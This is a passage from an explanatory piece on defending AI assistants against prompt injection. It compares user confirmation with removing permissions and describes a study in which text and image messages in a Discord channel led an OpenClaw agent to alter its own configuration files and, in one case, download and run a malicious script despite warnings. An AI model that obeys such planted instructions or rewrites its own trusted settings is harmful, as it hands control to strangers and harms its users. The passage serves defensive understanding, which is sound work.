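User confirmation works the same way whether the command was written in white or faint text, hidden by resizing or in plain sight. If a model obeys 47% of attacks and users wrongly approve one malicious request in ten (an invented figure), 4.7% of attacks succeed, assuming the two rates are independent. Trail of Bits didn't test how often users approve such requests, and people who see many harmless requests may start approving them without reading.

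Removing a permission is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If the clerk's assistant can read invoices but can't send money, a command to pay the supplier has no effect even if the model follows it. This is less convenient because the clerk has to make the payment.

An attack on OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to chat services, shows the danger of giving an agent too much access. Chen and colleagues simulated an OpenClaw agent in a Discord channel where strangers could send it messages. Its instructions included repeated warnings not to obey those messages. The researchers tried to make the agent change its own configuration files, which it would read and trust every time it started. When they searched for attacks that used only text messages, they succeeded in 32% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in none with GPT-5.5. Attacks that combined a text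 message with an image succeeded in 100% and 90% of cases, respectively.

An attack using one message and one image made a real OpenClaw agent running Gemini download and run a malicious script. Warnings to the model did not stop it at any step. The attack could not have given later commands lasting authority if the agent had been unable to change its configuration while answering strangers.

Limits on actions don't protect the user from a false answer. If a planted line makes the assistant report that the invoice is already approved, or an altered image makes it report the wrong total, the model hasn't called any tool, so there is no action to confirm. The company needs a separate check for facts that matter. Ordinary software can compare the bank account on the invoice with the one in the company's records, and if they differ, the clerk can call the supplier on a number that didn't come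 from the invoice.
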